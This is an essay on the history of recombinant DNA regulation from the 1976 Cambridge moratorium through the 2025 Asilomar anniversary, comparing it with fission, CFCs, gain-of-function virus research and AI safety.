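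Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. After a local weekly newspaper took up the story, the city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the same day that the NIH issued its guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes curious residents flooding City Hall and high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land". According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations such as P3 and EK2, because most people in the room would not understand them.

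On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the moratorium covered only work at P3 and P4, so scientists could continue experiments at lower containment levels. The council later extended it for another three months.

It also voted to create a citizens' review board. In a letter that August, the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected suggestions that the board should include supporters and opponents of the research alongside neutral residents. The members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. None had experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day, and they met twice a week for four months, hearing both sides as a jury would.

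In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some local additions. One addition, included in the ordinance that the Cambridge City Council adopted in February 1977, required each institution to prepare a manual of its procedures. Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance, which passed unanimously, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

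The dispute delayed the riskier work in Cambridge for about seven months. Lay people who studied the evidence reached much the same conclusion as the NIH. This undermines the claim, common among scientists at the time, that public involvement would lead to prohibition. The ordinance also applied to private laboratories in the city, which the federal guidelines did not bind.

### Could laboratory *E. coli* start an epidemic?

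The case for relaxing the rules depended largely on how K-12 behaved outside the laboratory. By 1976, scientists had some data from volunteers who had swallowed the bacterium. It came through the gut alive but did not normally establish itself there. Singer also cites a test in which someone swallowed about 100 billion particles of lambda, a bacterial virus used to carry foreign DNA, and none could be detected in the person's faeces.

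In June 1977 about fifty scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether recombinant DNA could turn K-12 into an epidemic organism. Many were specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria, the expertise that Ephraim Anderson had found lacking in the plasmid group at Asilomar. They reviewed existing studies, including the feeding tests, and considered the rates at which plasmids move between bacteria and the many separate traits that a gut bacterium needs to cause disease and spread. Researchers had deliberately moved genes from *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, into K-12, and it still did not cause the disease. Since they had failed to make K-12 dangerous on purpose, it seemed very unlikely that anyone would do so by accident.

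The chair, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, told Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen through laboratory work with inserted DNA. Some participants thought this summary went too far. Bruce Levin, a population biologist, wrote that the group had reached no such agreement about whether K-12 might pass its foreign DNA to wild strains of *E. coli*, which live readily in the gut. A bacterium could also harm the person who swallowed it without starting an epidemic.

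Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH ran a more direct test. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because a tiny dose can infect a mouse and a blood test for antibodies reveals the infection. They put the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12 in a P4 laboratory, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. If bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal, this experiment had a good chance of detecting it.

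They published the main results in March 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the virus's DNA in a plasmid did not infect any mice, and neither did the purified plasmid. The virus's genes were still intact, because the viral DNA became infectious once the scientists cut it out of the plasmid. Some lambda preparations carrying two copies joined end to end did cause infections when injected, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

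Most biologists found this reassuring, since putting the virus's DNA into bacteria had made it much less infectious. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected that the few positive results mattered more, because they showed that viral genes could reach an animal by a new route. Both interpretations are fair. The experiment was good evidence that bacteria carrying tumour virus DNA, one of the main fears since 1971, were less dangerous than the virus itself. It provided little evidence about other hazards, such as bacteria that make a toxin or a hormone inside the gut.

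### Why Congress passed nothing

While scientists were gathering this evidence, Congress was considering laws that would cover everyone. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes bills ranging from a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment to a licensing system for scientists and laboratories. Four committees held extensive hearings in 1977. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, cleared their full committees, but neither reached a floor vote.

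Congress failed to pass a law on recombinant DNA research for several reasons. Lawmakers disagreed about whether to create a new commission, as Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217 proposed, or leave control with the existing health department. They also disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones like those in Cambridge. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the tougher bills, and the Falmouth conclusions gave them a strong argument. In September 1977 Stanley Cohen circulated results showing that *E. coli* could join mouse DNA to a plasmid inside a living cell, which he took as a sign that such combinations also arise in nature. Critics replied that he had treated the cells in ways that do not occur in nature. Kennedy nevertheless withdrew support for his own bill that month, citing the new evidence. No accident had occurred to keep up the pressure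 for a law, either.

A more modest bill, S. 2234, followed in January 1980. It would only have required people outside the NIH system to report their work to the government, and Congress took no action on it either.

Private companies could ignore the NIH guidelines unless they took federal money or worked somewhere with its own rules. Johnson reports that most chose to comply, and many submitted their plans to the RAC for approval. A company that ignored the guidelines and then had an accident would have been in a weak position in court, and might also have revived the bills in Congress. But nobody could inspect a company's laboratory under the guidelines or fine it for a breach, so the evidence of compliance comes largely from what companies chose to disclose.

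### Britain's rules

Britain began earlier, and its rules eventually bound companies too. After the July 1974 letter, the government appointed a working party under Lord Ashby. It reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and concluded that the work should continue with precautions because of its likely benefits. A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, produced a code of practice in 1976. The government then set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) to review individual experiments. Its members included scientists and representatives of trade unions, employers and the general public, a much broader group than the RAC had at the time.

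Singer found the British and American codes broadly similar. The British definitions of the lower physical containment levels were somewhat stricter, while the NIH's P4 was stricter than the British equivalent. The British code prohibited no experiments outright and left GMAG to judge each case.

British scientists at first submitted their plans to GMAG voluntarily. From August 1978, regulations under Britain's 1974 workplace safety law made notification compulsory for universities and companies. Britain had a binding rule for industry about four years after the letter, while Congress never passed one. Having the safety law already in place probably helped, because ministers could add regulations to it without a fight over a new bill.

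Britain also relaxed its controls from about 1979, using a method that Sydney Brenner had suggested. Assessors estimated how easily an organism could get into the human body, how likely its foreign gene was to work there, and how much damage the gene's product could do. They combined the three estimates to choose a level of containment. The method made it easier to see why one experiment needed stricter containment than another, though the estimates were still partly guesses.

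### From P3 to exempt in five years

The American relaxation is easiest to follow through one common experiment, a shotgun cloning of mouse DNA in K-12.

| Version of the guidelines | What the mouse experiment needed |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | P3 laboratory, EK2 host |
| December 1978 | P2 laboratory, EK2 host |
| January 1980 | P1 laboratory, EK1 host; the scientist notified only a local committee |
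| November 1980 | No change in containment; the NIH mainly eased the rules for other hosts and for notification |
| July 1981 | Exempt from the guidelines |
| April 1982 | Still exempt |

In 1976 a scientist needed a restricted laboratory with special ventilation and a strain of bacteria that was difficult to grow. By early 1980 that scientist could work on an open bench with ordinary K-12. Johnson estimates that about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the changes affected most of the field.

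The 1978 revision took the longest to negotiate. The RAC began discussing changes in May 1977, and the NIH proposed a new version that September. The NIH then held public meetings, published an environmental assessment and issued a second proposal before finishing the revision in December 1978. The new version set a procedure for later changes, which required the NIH to publish each proposal at least thirty days before a RAC meeting and the committee to discuss it in public. Revisions came much faster after that.

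In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the RAC backed this version by 17 votes to 3, and it took effect in April.

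### How much of the relaxation came from evidence?

The evidence largely explains which rules the NIH relaxed. The NIH made the biggest reductions for K-12, the host that scientists had studied most, and kept closer control over toxins and dangerous disease agents. When the Asilomar organisers asked for strict rules at the start, they had intended them to be relaxed in response to data.

The timing is harder to explain by evidence alone. The RAC began work on revisions a month before the Falmouth meeting. The polyoma results came out in March 1979, about three months after the first large reduction in containment. The NIH published its proposed plan for a wider programme of risk assessment only in April 1979, after it had already decided that much of the risk was small. According to Johnson, the exemption of July 1981 followed a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees,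 not a new experiment.

Scientists had strong reasons to want faster changes, because the rules were expensive and slow to follow, the weakened strains were awkward to use, and Americans feared losing ground to Europeans working under easier conditions. Commercial pressure grew later, as investors put large sums into new biotechnology companies and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in June 1980 that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. By then the NIH had moved the mouse experiment down to P1, so commerce cannot account for most of the early relaxation.

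Experience also supported relaxing the rules, since laboratories did more and more of this work and nobody reported an illness caused by recombinant DNA. In the first few years this evidence was weaker than it looked, because containment might have prevented harm. It became more persuasive after 1980, when many scientists were working with much less containment.

On balance, the evidence justified most of the relaxation, but pressure from scientists probably determined its timing and extent. If the NIH had waited for the polyoma results, it would have made the first large reduction only a few months later. The defeat of the voluntary code in 1982 suggests that this pressure had limits, even on a committee made up largely of scientists.

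### Insulin and the first releases

Companies were close to selling products by the time the NIH relaxed its rules. Genentech, which Herbert Boyer had co-founded in 1976, announced in September 1978 that it and its academic partners had made human insulin in *E. coli*. They had built the insulin gene chemically, which avoided the strict rules for DNA taken from human tissue. That month the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert, who was pursuing the natural gene, took his team to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England because the work required P4 containment. They failed after contaminating their samples with rat DNA. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Genentech's insulin in October 1982. Eli Lilly sold it as Humulin, the first drug made with recombinant DNA.

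In 1980 Biogen, a Swiss-based company, announced plans for a plant in Cambridge, and the city council revived its review board to consider rules for commercial production. Vellucci told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that it "could become a giant industry".

Containment could not work for agricultural products that had to be used outside the laboratory. The 1976 guidelines had banned all deliberate releases, but later versions let the NIH approve exceptions. In 1983 it approved a field test by Steven Lindow of the University of California, Berkeley, who had removed a gene from a common plant bacterium so that it would no longer help frost form on crops. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and others sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because the NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility for biotechnology products among existing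 agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture. In April 1987 a scientist in a full protective suit sprayed a company's version of the bacterium on a strawberry patch in California.

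## Was the recombinant DNA response well timed?

The biologists moved fast by the calendar. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, an article for the conference's 25th anniversary, Russo counted from 1973 and called the response "remarkably swift". The response looks slower if the count starts earlier or continues until there was a binding rule.

The first credible expert warning was probably Robert Pollack's telephone call to Paul Berg on 28 June 1971. The first working demonstration came in March 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer got *E. coli* to copy a recombinant plasmid.

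| | To the voluntary moratorium, July 1974 | To the binding NIH guidelines, June 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning interval | 3 years | 5 years |
| Capability interval | 1 year 4 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Harm interval | No value | No value |

Pollack's warning was private. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall that Pollack and Joseph Sambrook drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers but never sent it. Counting from Singer and Söll's letter of July 1973, which they meant for publication, the moratorium came only a year after the warning.

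The capability interval depends on the hazard. Cohen and Boyer's plasmid combined resistance to two drugs, so work much like the first type of experiment in the 1974 letter had been going on for sixteen months. But no one had reported putting tumour virus DNA into *E. coli* by then, so the interval was negative for the experiment that alarmed Pollack.

Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had done millions of experiments in twenty years without any documented hazard to public health. Berg later put the number at hundreds of millions in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), an article for the Nobel Prize website.

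It is hard to argue from these figures that the biologists were late in dealing with laboratory accidents. The intervals can't show whether the biologists needed to act at all.

### Grace's comparison with AI safety

Katja Grace wrote her 2015 study of Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk. She wanted to know whether efforts to prepare for advanced AI were unrealistically ambitious. After talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she picked six features that make such efforts look unpromising and checked whether Asilomar shared them.

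| Feature | Asilomar | AI safety work in 2015, in Grace's view |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the problem is unlike earlier ones | Partly: the organisms would be new, but gloves and quarantine would still help | More novel |
| Low concern among leading scientists | No: leading molecular biologists raised the alarm | AI researchers rarely led the effort |
| Complex prediction | Yes | About as speculative |
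| Specific solution, of little use if the danger is unreal | Mostly, except for better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| Low feedback: few chances to learn from mistakes | Yes: nobody can recall an escaped organism | Similar, though hard to compare |
| Early action, fifteen years or more ahead | No | Yes, for the most part |

The last row matters most for timing. David Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered discussion of distant benefits, such as gene therapy and crops that need no nitrogen fertiliser, but not of distant risks. Even some of the experiments that the organisers ruled out altogether were already possible. The ten-litre limit on cultures concerned manufacturing that was still to come, but not far off, since trials of recombinant insulin in people began in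 1980.

Nobody seems to have prepared earlier, either. Baltimore said the new methods took him completely by surprise. Asilomar is therefore decent evidence that scientists can respond quickly to a hazard in their own laboratories, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can prepare for one fifteen years away.

Grace concluded that the feared dangers "appear to have been close to non-existent". This doesn't mean the 1974 committee forecast badly. Berg told her that its members had thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none could say the risk was zero.

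Grace then considered two ways events might have gone differently. In one, everything looks the same to the scientists in 1975, but the experiments are about as dangerous as the pessimists feared. She thinks the guidelines would have helped somewhat, but less than people expected, because the weakened bacteria were hardier than they seemed. The geneticist George Church told her that his group later retested such strains and found that they could survive on nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open.

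How much the guidelines would have helped also depends on the size of the harm. Grace supposes that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the rate. The precautions would halve the problem if each escape gave people a stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. (If escapes happened at random, the chance of at least one in a year would fall from 99.999 per cent to 99.75 per cent.) This kind of containment therefore suits harms that people can recover from.

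In the other scenario, the experiments look much more dangerous to the scientists at the time. They could have moved some experiments into stricter categories, and they did ban a few outright. But they had no level of containment above "high", and Grace doubts that they would have shut down a large part of their field because of a shared feeling of moderate risk. Many were eager to continue their experiments and keep outside regulators away, and some opposed any restriction on science on principle. The successful seven-month pause is weak evidence that they would have accepted a shutdown, since giving up a few experiments for a while is much easier than giving up a career.

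### "A shade comes over your eyes"

Another reason for doubt is that the scientists seem to have judged their own experiments safer than other people's. Berg noticed that they readily admitted the risks in others' work but not in their own, and said that everybody wanted to "draw a circle around their work". James Watson described the same attitude, that one's own system was safe but there was no reason to assume a neighbour's was. Maxine Singer thought younger scientists were more likely to raise broad social questions, unless they were doing the research under discussion.

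Pollack said that "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work. He worked next to people who used these techniques, but he did not need them for his own research, so he was free to worry. He thought that if he had needed them, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

A more innocent explanation may be that each scientist knew his or her own experiment best, and all the experiments were in fact safe. Grace replies that a difference in information should have disappeared once well-informed people talked to each other. Her evidence consists of recollections, and nobody measured the effect. Some scientists also acted against their own interests. Berg gave up an experiment he wanted to do, and Cohen and Boyer signed a letter restricting a technique they had just invented. Still, four people close to the events describe the same bias, so it was probably real.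 It would tend to make a field slow to restrict its own favourite experiments, which may help explain why the first warning came from someone with nothing to lose.

### The case that it was excessive

The complaint that precautions hold back research predates the moratorium. Yi quotes Francis Black of Yale warning at the tumour virus meeting of January 1973 that precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay the control of cancer.

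Watson signed the 1974 letter but later turned against the whole exercise, as the title of his *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly* (1978) shows. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Initial feelings on Asilomar meeting, James Watson*, he recalled a delay of a couple of years in which he "just thought about regulations, not about science". He wrote in 1979 that he would not spend a penny finding out whether recombinant DNA could cause new diseases.

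Cohen objected more to the atmosphere. He said the conference had "almost religious fervor" and became "a sort of witch hunt", and that for the first time he saw scientists afraid to speak their minds about science. Boyer called it counterproductive. David Hogness of Stanford, who had also signed the letter, argued in 1977 that regulation would create a costly bureaucracy whose only known effect was to hold back benefits. His example was insulin, which was in short supply and scientists already knew how to make in bacteria.

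The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis thought the biologists should have known that the work was safe. He wrote to Berg in September 1974 that bacteria in the gut must be picking up foreign DNA all the time. If such combinations had any advantage in nature, he argued, they would already be widespread, so laboratory versions would die out. His claim about gut bacteria has held up well, since biologists now know that microbes routinely take up foreign DNA. But Davis had very little data, and he accepted that laboratory workers, whom Berg had felt he had no right to endanger, might still catch an infection.

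Berg later conceded that the scientists had overestimated the risks. But they had lacked data to go on, he said, and he thought the cautious choice had been sensible. Baltimore said that opinion in 1975 ranged from next to no risk to great danger, and that the actual risk turned out to be at the low end. Grace found no strong argument for safety that the scientists should have spotted in advance, and tentatively sided with the majority who had thought the concern worth acting on.

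Berg and Baltimore also point to benefits that did not depend on the hazard being real. Many newcomers to the field were biochemists with no training in handling microbes. Berg remembered experienced microbiologists being appalled to see students pour gallons of bacterial culture down the drain. The guidelines made the newcomers learn safer habits, which also protected them from natural germs. Berg believed that scientists gained the public's trust because they raised the problem themselves, even though this hindered their own work somewhat, and let reporters watch them argue about it. Baltimore was proud of the episode for a similar reason. He thought society could have blocked the research if scientists had not been honest with it.

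The charge of excess is stronger against the NIH rules than against the moratorium, which was short and narrow. Most of the lost time Watson describes came afterwards, while scientists waited for weakened hosts and then worked under the stricter rules. But the rules are hard to blame for much delay in new medicines. Berg and Singer report that useful products took longer than expected because manipulating genes turned out to be harder than anyone had thought.

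Berg and Singer admired how the recombinant DNA rules started strict and then loosened, and wanted other regulators to do the same. They complained that agencies often act only after something dramatic goes wrong, or keep strict rules long after they know that a risk is minimal. Although the laboratory rules relaxed quickly, suspicion of the technique lasted much longer. In 1995, for example, regulators still applied tougher requirements to crops with precise, known genetic changes than to conventionally bred crops with unknown ones.

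### The case that it was late or too narrow

Other critics think the biologists answered the wrong question. The historian Sheldon Krimsky argued that the organisers looked for hazards mainly in experiments they were keen to do, and so ignored commercial uses and misuse. He also criticised the guest list, which included few people from the health sciences and nobody representing environmental interests. The organisers could have asked professional associations in infectious disease or immunology for nominations. Krimsky thought they avoided this because they feared losing control of the issues.

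Susan Wright, another historian of the controversy, thinks the narrow agenda had a political purpose. In an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, she calls the Asilomar conference "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. She says this required the organisers to exclude the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. The dates fit her account, since the NIH had set up its advisory committee four months before the conference.

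Berg and Singer agree that the exclusions were deliberate but give a different reason. They say there was little time, and the wider applications were speculative and a long way off. Berg wrote that the organisers expected to deal with the excluded issues "as they became imminent and estimable".

This defence works better for some subjects than for others. Human genetic engineering was already a familiar worry. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, reports that the medical press was discussing it widely by 1973. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist at the conference, complained in the year of the conference that nobody there had explicitly considered the long-term engineering of plants, animals and eventually people (Inf'OGM, 2025). But no one in 1975 could edit the genes of a human embryo, so postponing that discussion did little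 harm.

Commercial use was much closer, since Stanford had already quietly applied for its patent on gene cloning. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, argues that if the application had become public, people would have seen the scientists' self-regulation as a way of getting rich. That seems right, and it makes the silence about it hard to excuse.

*Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that scientists feared public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology, but sixteen months after Asilomar they were having that debate anyway in Cambridge City Hall, on less friendly terms. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run, but that in the end it has produced "reactive distrust". Berg claimed the opposite, and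 neither offers a measurement. The Cambridge episode gives some support to both, because residents at first distrusted Harvard's scientists, but the residents' review board eventually agreed with them.

### The Soviet weapons programme as a test

Excluding biological weapons is the organisers' hardest decision to defend. When Baltimore ruled the subject out, the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that the programme had used recombinant DNA methods. At the time of Asilomar, many people thought the matter had been settled by the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which was a month from taking effect.

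By Berg's own standard, the organisers were wrong to leave military use of the technique off the agenda. Such use was imminent in 1975, although they had no way of knowing it. Krimsky and Wright were right that the omission was important.

It is much less clear that a better agenda would have achieved anything. A resolution against weapons would have needed the support of delegates who were breaking a treaty on the same subject, and a state that ignored the treaty was unlikely to obey a conference of biologists. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the convention has no provisions for verification, partly because weapons programmes are difficult to identify. Some participants did try to address military uses. The plasmid group urged governments in its report to prohibit them by treaty, and Baltimore wrote to the US arms control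 agency after the conference to ask whether the convention already covered them. At most, an open discussion might have made scientists more alert and added to the pressure for inspections.

### The 2025 anniversary

About 300 people met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember the 1975 conference in three incompatible ways: as a model of ethical self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist attempt to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

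Participants in the 1975 meeting mostly spoke well of it. The Nobel laureate Richard Roberts, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, praised the meeting and the motives behind it. The lawyer Alexander Capron's memory was more mixed. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he described scientists queuing for a payphone to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard about. He said the meeting was about dangers, but the participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be".

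Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the same programme that putting the experts in a room was the right approach in 1975, but that he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science moves forward. He and Casadevall call the old fears "greatly overstated" and the conference "a remarkable success story". These two views are compatible if we judge the decision by what its makers knew at the time.

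The 2025 meeting covered pathogens and weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and public involvement, rather than a single question. The organisers soon gave up on agreeing one statement for each theme, and participants instead spent three months drafting "entreaties", or earnest requests for consideration. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 of them were endorsed by at least a tenth of the attendees, which was enough for publication.

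One entreaty condemns biological weapons, which partly makes up for their omission in 1975. Another proposes levels of access to biological data for AI models, based on those for laboratory containment. The discussion behind this proposal included a warning about voluntary safeguards, citing Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left out viruses known to cause human disease, but within a month an outside user had added them back and published the result.

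*Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the Making Science Public blog, argues that the scientists of 1975 bound themselves, which gave the NIH a promise it could turn into rules. People who sign an entreaty ask others to act without committing to anything themselves. The contrast is fair, although the 1975 group had an easier task because it had only one technique to discuss and a funding agency was waiting for its advice.

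Kosmehl attended the meeting with a grant and works for a group that campaigns on genetically modified seeds. She wrote in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025) that she found more interest at the meeting in winning public trust than in asking why scientists had lost it. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes crop biotechnology in Africa, instead wanted a better count of the benefits lost through caution. Roberts thought the meeting lacked a clear agenda.

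It had its own gaps. Cobb reports that there was no debate about altering human embryos or about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, though the organisers had proposed discussing the virus work. This infuriated Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such experiments. The participants readily agreed to oppose mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which is perhaps a decade away, but they could not agree about viruses that laboratories had been making since 2011.

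## What happened with other powerful technologies?

The danger that biologists feared in 1974 turned out to be small. With some other technologies, the danger was real, one person ignored the restriction, or scientists raised the alarm long before anyone could do the dangerous thing. The table compares five such cases with recombinant DNA. It shows the time to the first restriction of any kind, including voluntary ones, and choosing different dates would change several entries.

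| Technology | First credible warning | First restriction | Warning interval | Capability interval | Harm interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | June 1971 | Moratorium, July 1974 | 3 years | 1 year 4 months | No value |
| Nuclear fission | February 1939 | Secrecy over uranium papers, mid-1940 | About 1½ years | −5 years | −5 years |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | June 1974 | Oregon's aerosol law, June 1975 | 1 year | 47 years | −10 years, counting from the 1985 report of the ozone hole |
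| More dangerous viruses | October 2003 | H5N1 influenza pause, January 2012 | 8 years | About 4 months | Disputed |
| Heritable genome editing | March 2015 | Summit statement, December 2015 (some national laws are older) | 9 months | −3 years | −3 years |
| Mirror life | December 2024 | US funding ban, July 2026 | 1 year 7 months | Negative, size unknown | No value |

### Fission and the long wait for a treaty

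The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. If each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 Szilard began asking physicists in other laboratories not to publish their results on this question.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, in March and April. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had been holding back similar results in New York, then published theirs. Secrecy took hold only in mid-1940, with Europe at war, when American journals began sending uranium papers to a committee that could ask authors to delay them.

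The −5 years in the table refers only to publication, which physicists restricted five years before the first bomb. Nobody restricted work on the bomb itself. Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany but did not want the research to stop, and in August 1939 he helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support it.

It isn't clear how much the secrecy achieved. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, who also wrote the Asilomar study, finds that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. His campaign probably made physicists more aware of where their research could lead, and helped bring about later censorship. The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical, because Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb programme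 despite its security. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, political leaders briefly considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, countries would hand control of nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

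Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress passed a law putting American nuclear work under government control, but international rules took far longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, starting the negotiations earlier would not have helped much.

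The treaty was too late to prevent an arms race between the superpowers, but it may have been in time to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever built or acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. He also notes that Atoms for Peace, a 1953 American initiative to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons while producing much of the system that now restrains it.

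The physicists had much less say than the biologists over what happened next. Berg's committee could ask the NIH for rules and get them. Once governments wanted the bomb, an agreement among physicists could affect who learned of a result and when, but not whether the work went ahead.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that an American team developed in 1928 as a safer coolant for refrigerators, since they do not burn and are not very poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. In June 1974, a few weeks before the Berg letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that the gases would rise to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

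The 47-year capability interval for CFCs is long mainly because the hazard went unidentified for the first 46 years. The first response came quickly once Molina and Rowland had published. Oregon passed a law against CFC spray cans in June 1975, and federal agencies banned most of them nationwide from 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps.

CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans, which had cheap substitutes, than in refrigerators, foams and solvents, which governments mostly left unregulated. World production of CFCs began to rise again in the early 1980s. A quick first restriction can therefore be followed by years of little further action, which the intervals in the table don't show.

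In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third, in a decline that began in the late 1970s. The harm interval therefore depends on whether it is measured to the start of the damage or to the first report of it. Oregon acted ten years before the report but only about three years before the decline began. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that first required countries to cut CFC production, followed in September 1987, about two years after the report and roughly a decade after ozone levels started to fall.

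Negotiators agreed to the Montreal Protocol before there was proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Research flights over Antarctica gathered the strongest evidence at about the time of the signing, and scientists announced the results a couple of weeks later. The original treaty only required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s, but it also provided for regular scientific reviews. In 1990 governments agreed to end production altogether. The first ozone rules were too weak, whereas the first NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were too strict, but both could be revised and were later corrected.

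DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had also advertised in 1975 that it would stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. When three US senators reminded the company of this promise, it replied in early March 1988 that the evidence did not yet justify stopping. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and DuPont announced that it would phase the gases out. The promise had not defined "reputable evidence", so the company could decide for itself when the evidence was sufficient. By 1988 it was also working on substitutes to sell.

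### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In "gain-of-function" research, scientists give an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of this research is harmless. The argument is about the small part that could make a virus or other microbe more dangerous to people. Some scientists defend this work as a way to prepare for natural epidemics.

In October 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone did them, including work that would make a microbe spread more easily. The government created an advisory board the following year, but it had no power to stop anything. By late 2011 a Dutch and an American laboratory had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed more readily between mammals, and sent their papers to journals. The board asked the journals to leave out important details.

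In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year. During the pause, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and dropped its objection, and both were published in full.

People compared this with 1974 at the time. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow, who had helped write the plasmid report for Asilomar, did so in *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 “Affair”* (2012). But Berg's committee asked its colleagues to put off experiments that nobody had reported doing, while the influenza researchers stopped after finishing the most disputed experiments. The interval was only four months, but it included the events that the 2003 committee had wanted someone to review first.

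The US government then changed its rules repeatedly:

- **March 2012.** The government issued its first policy for overseeing such research.
- **October 2014.** After federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House paused funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- **December 2017.** The NIH lifted the funding pause and added an extra review step for new grants, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.
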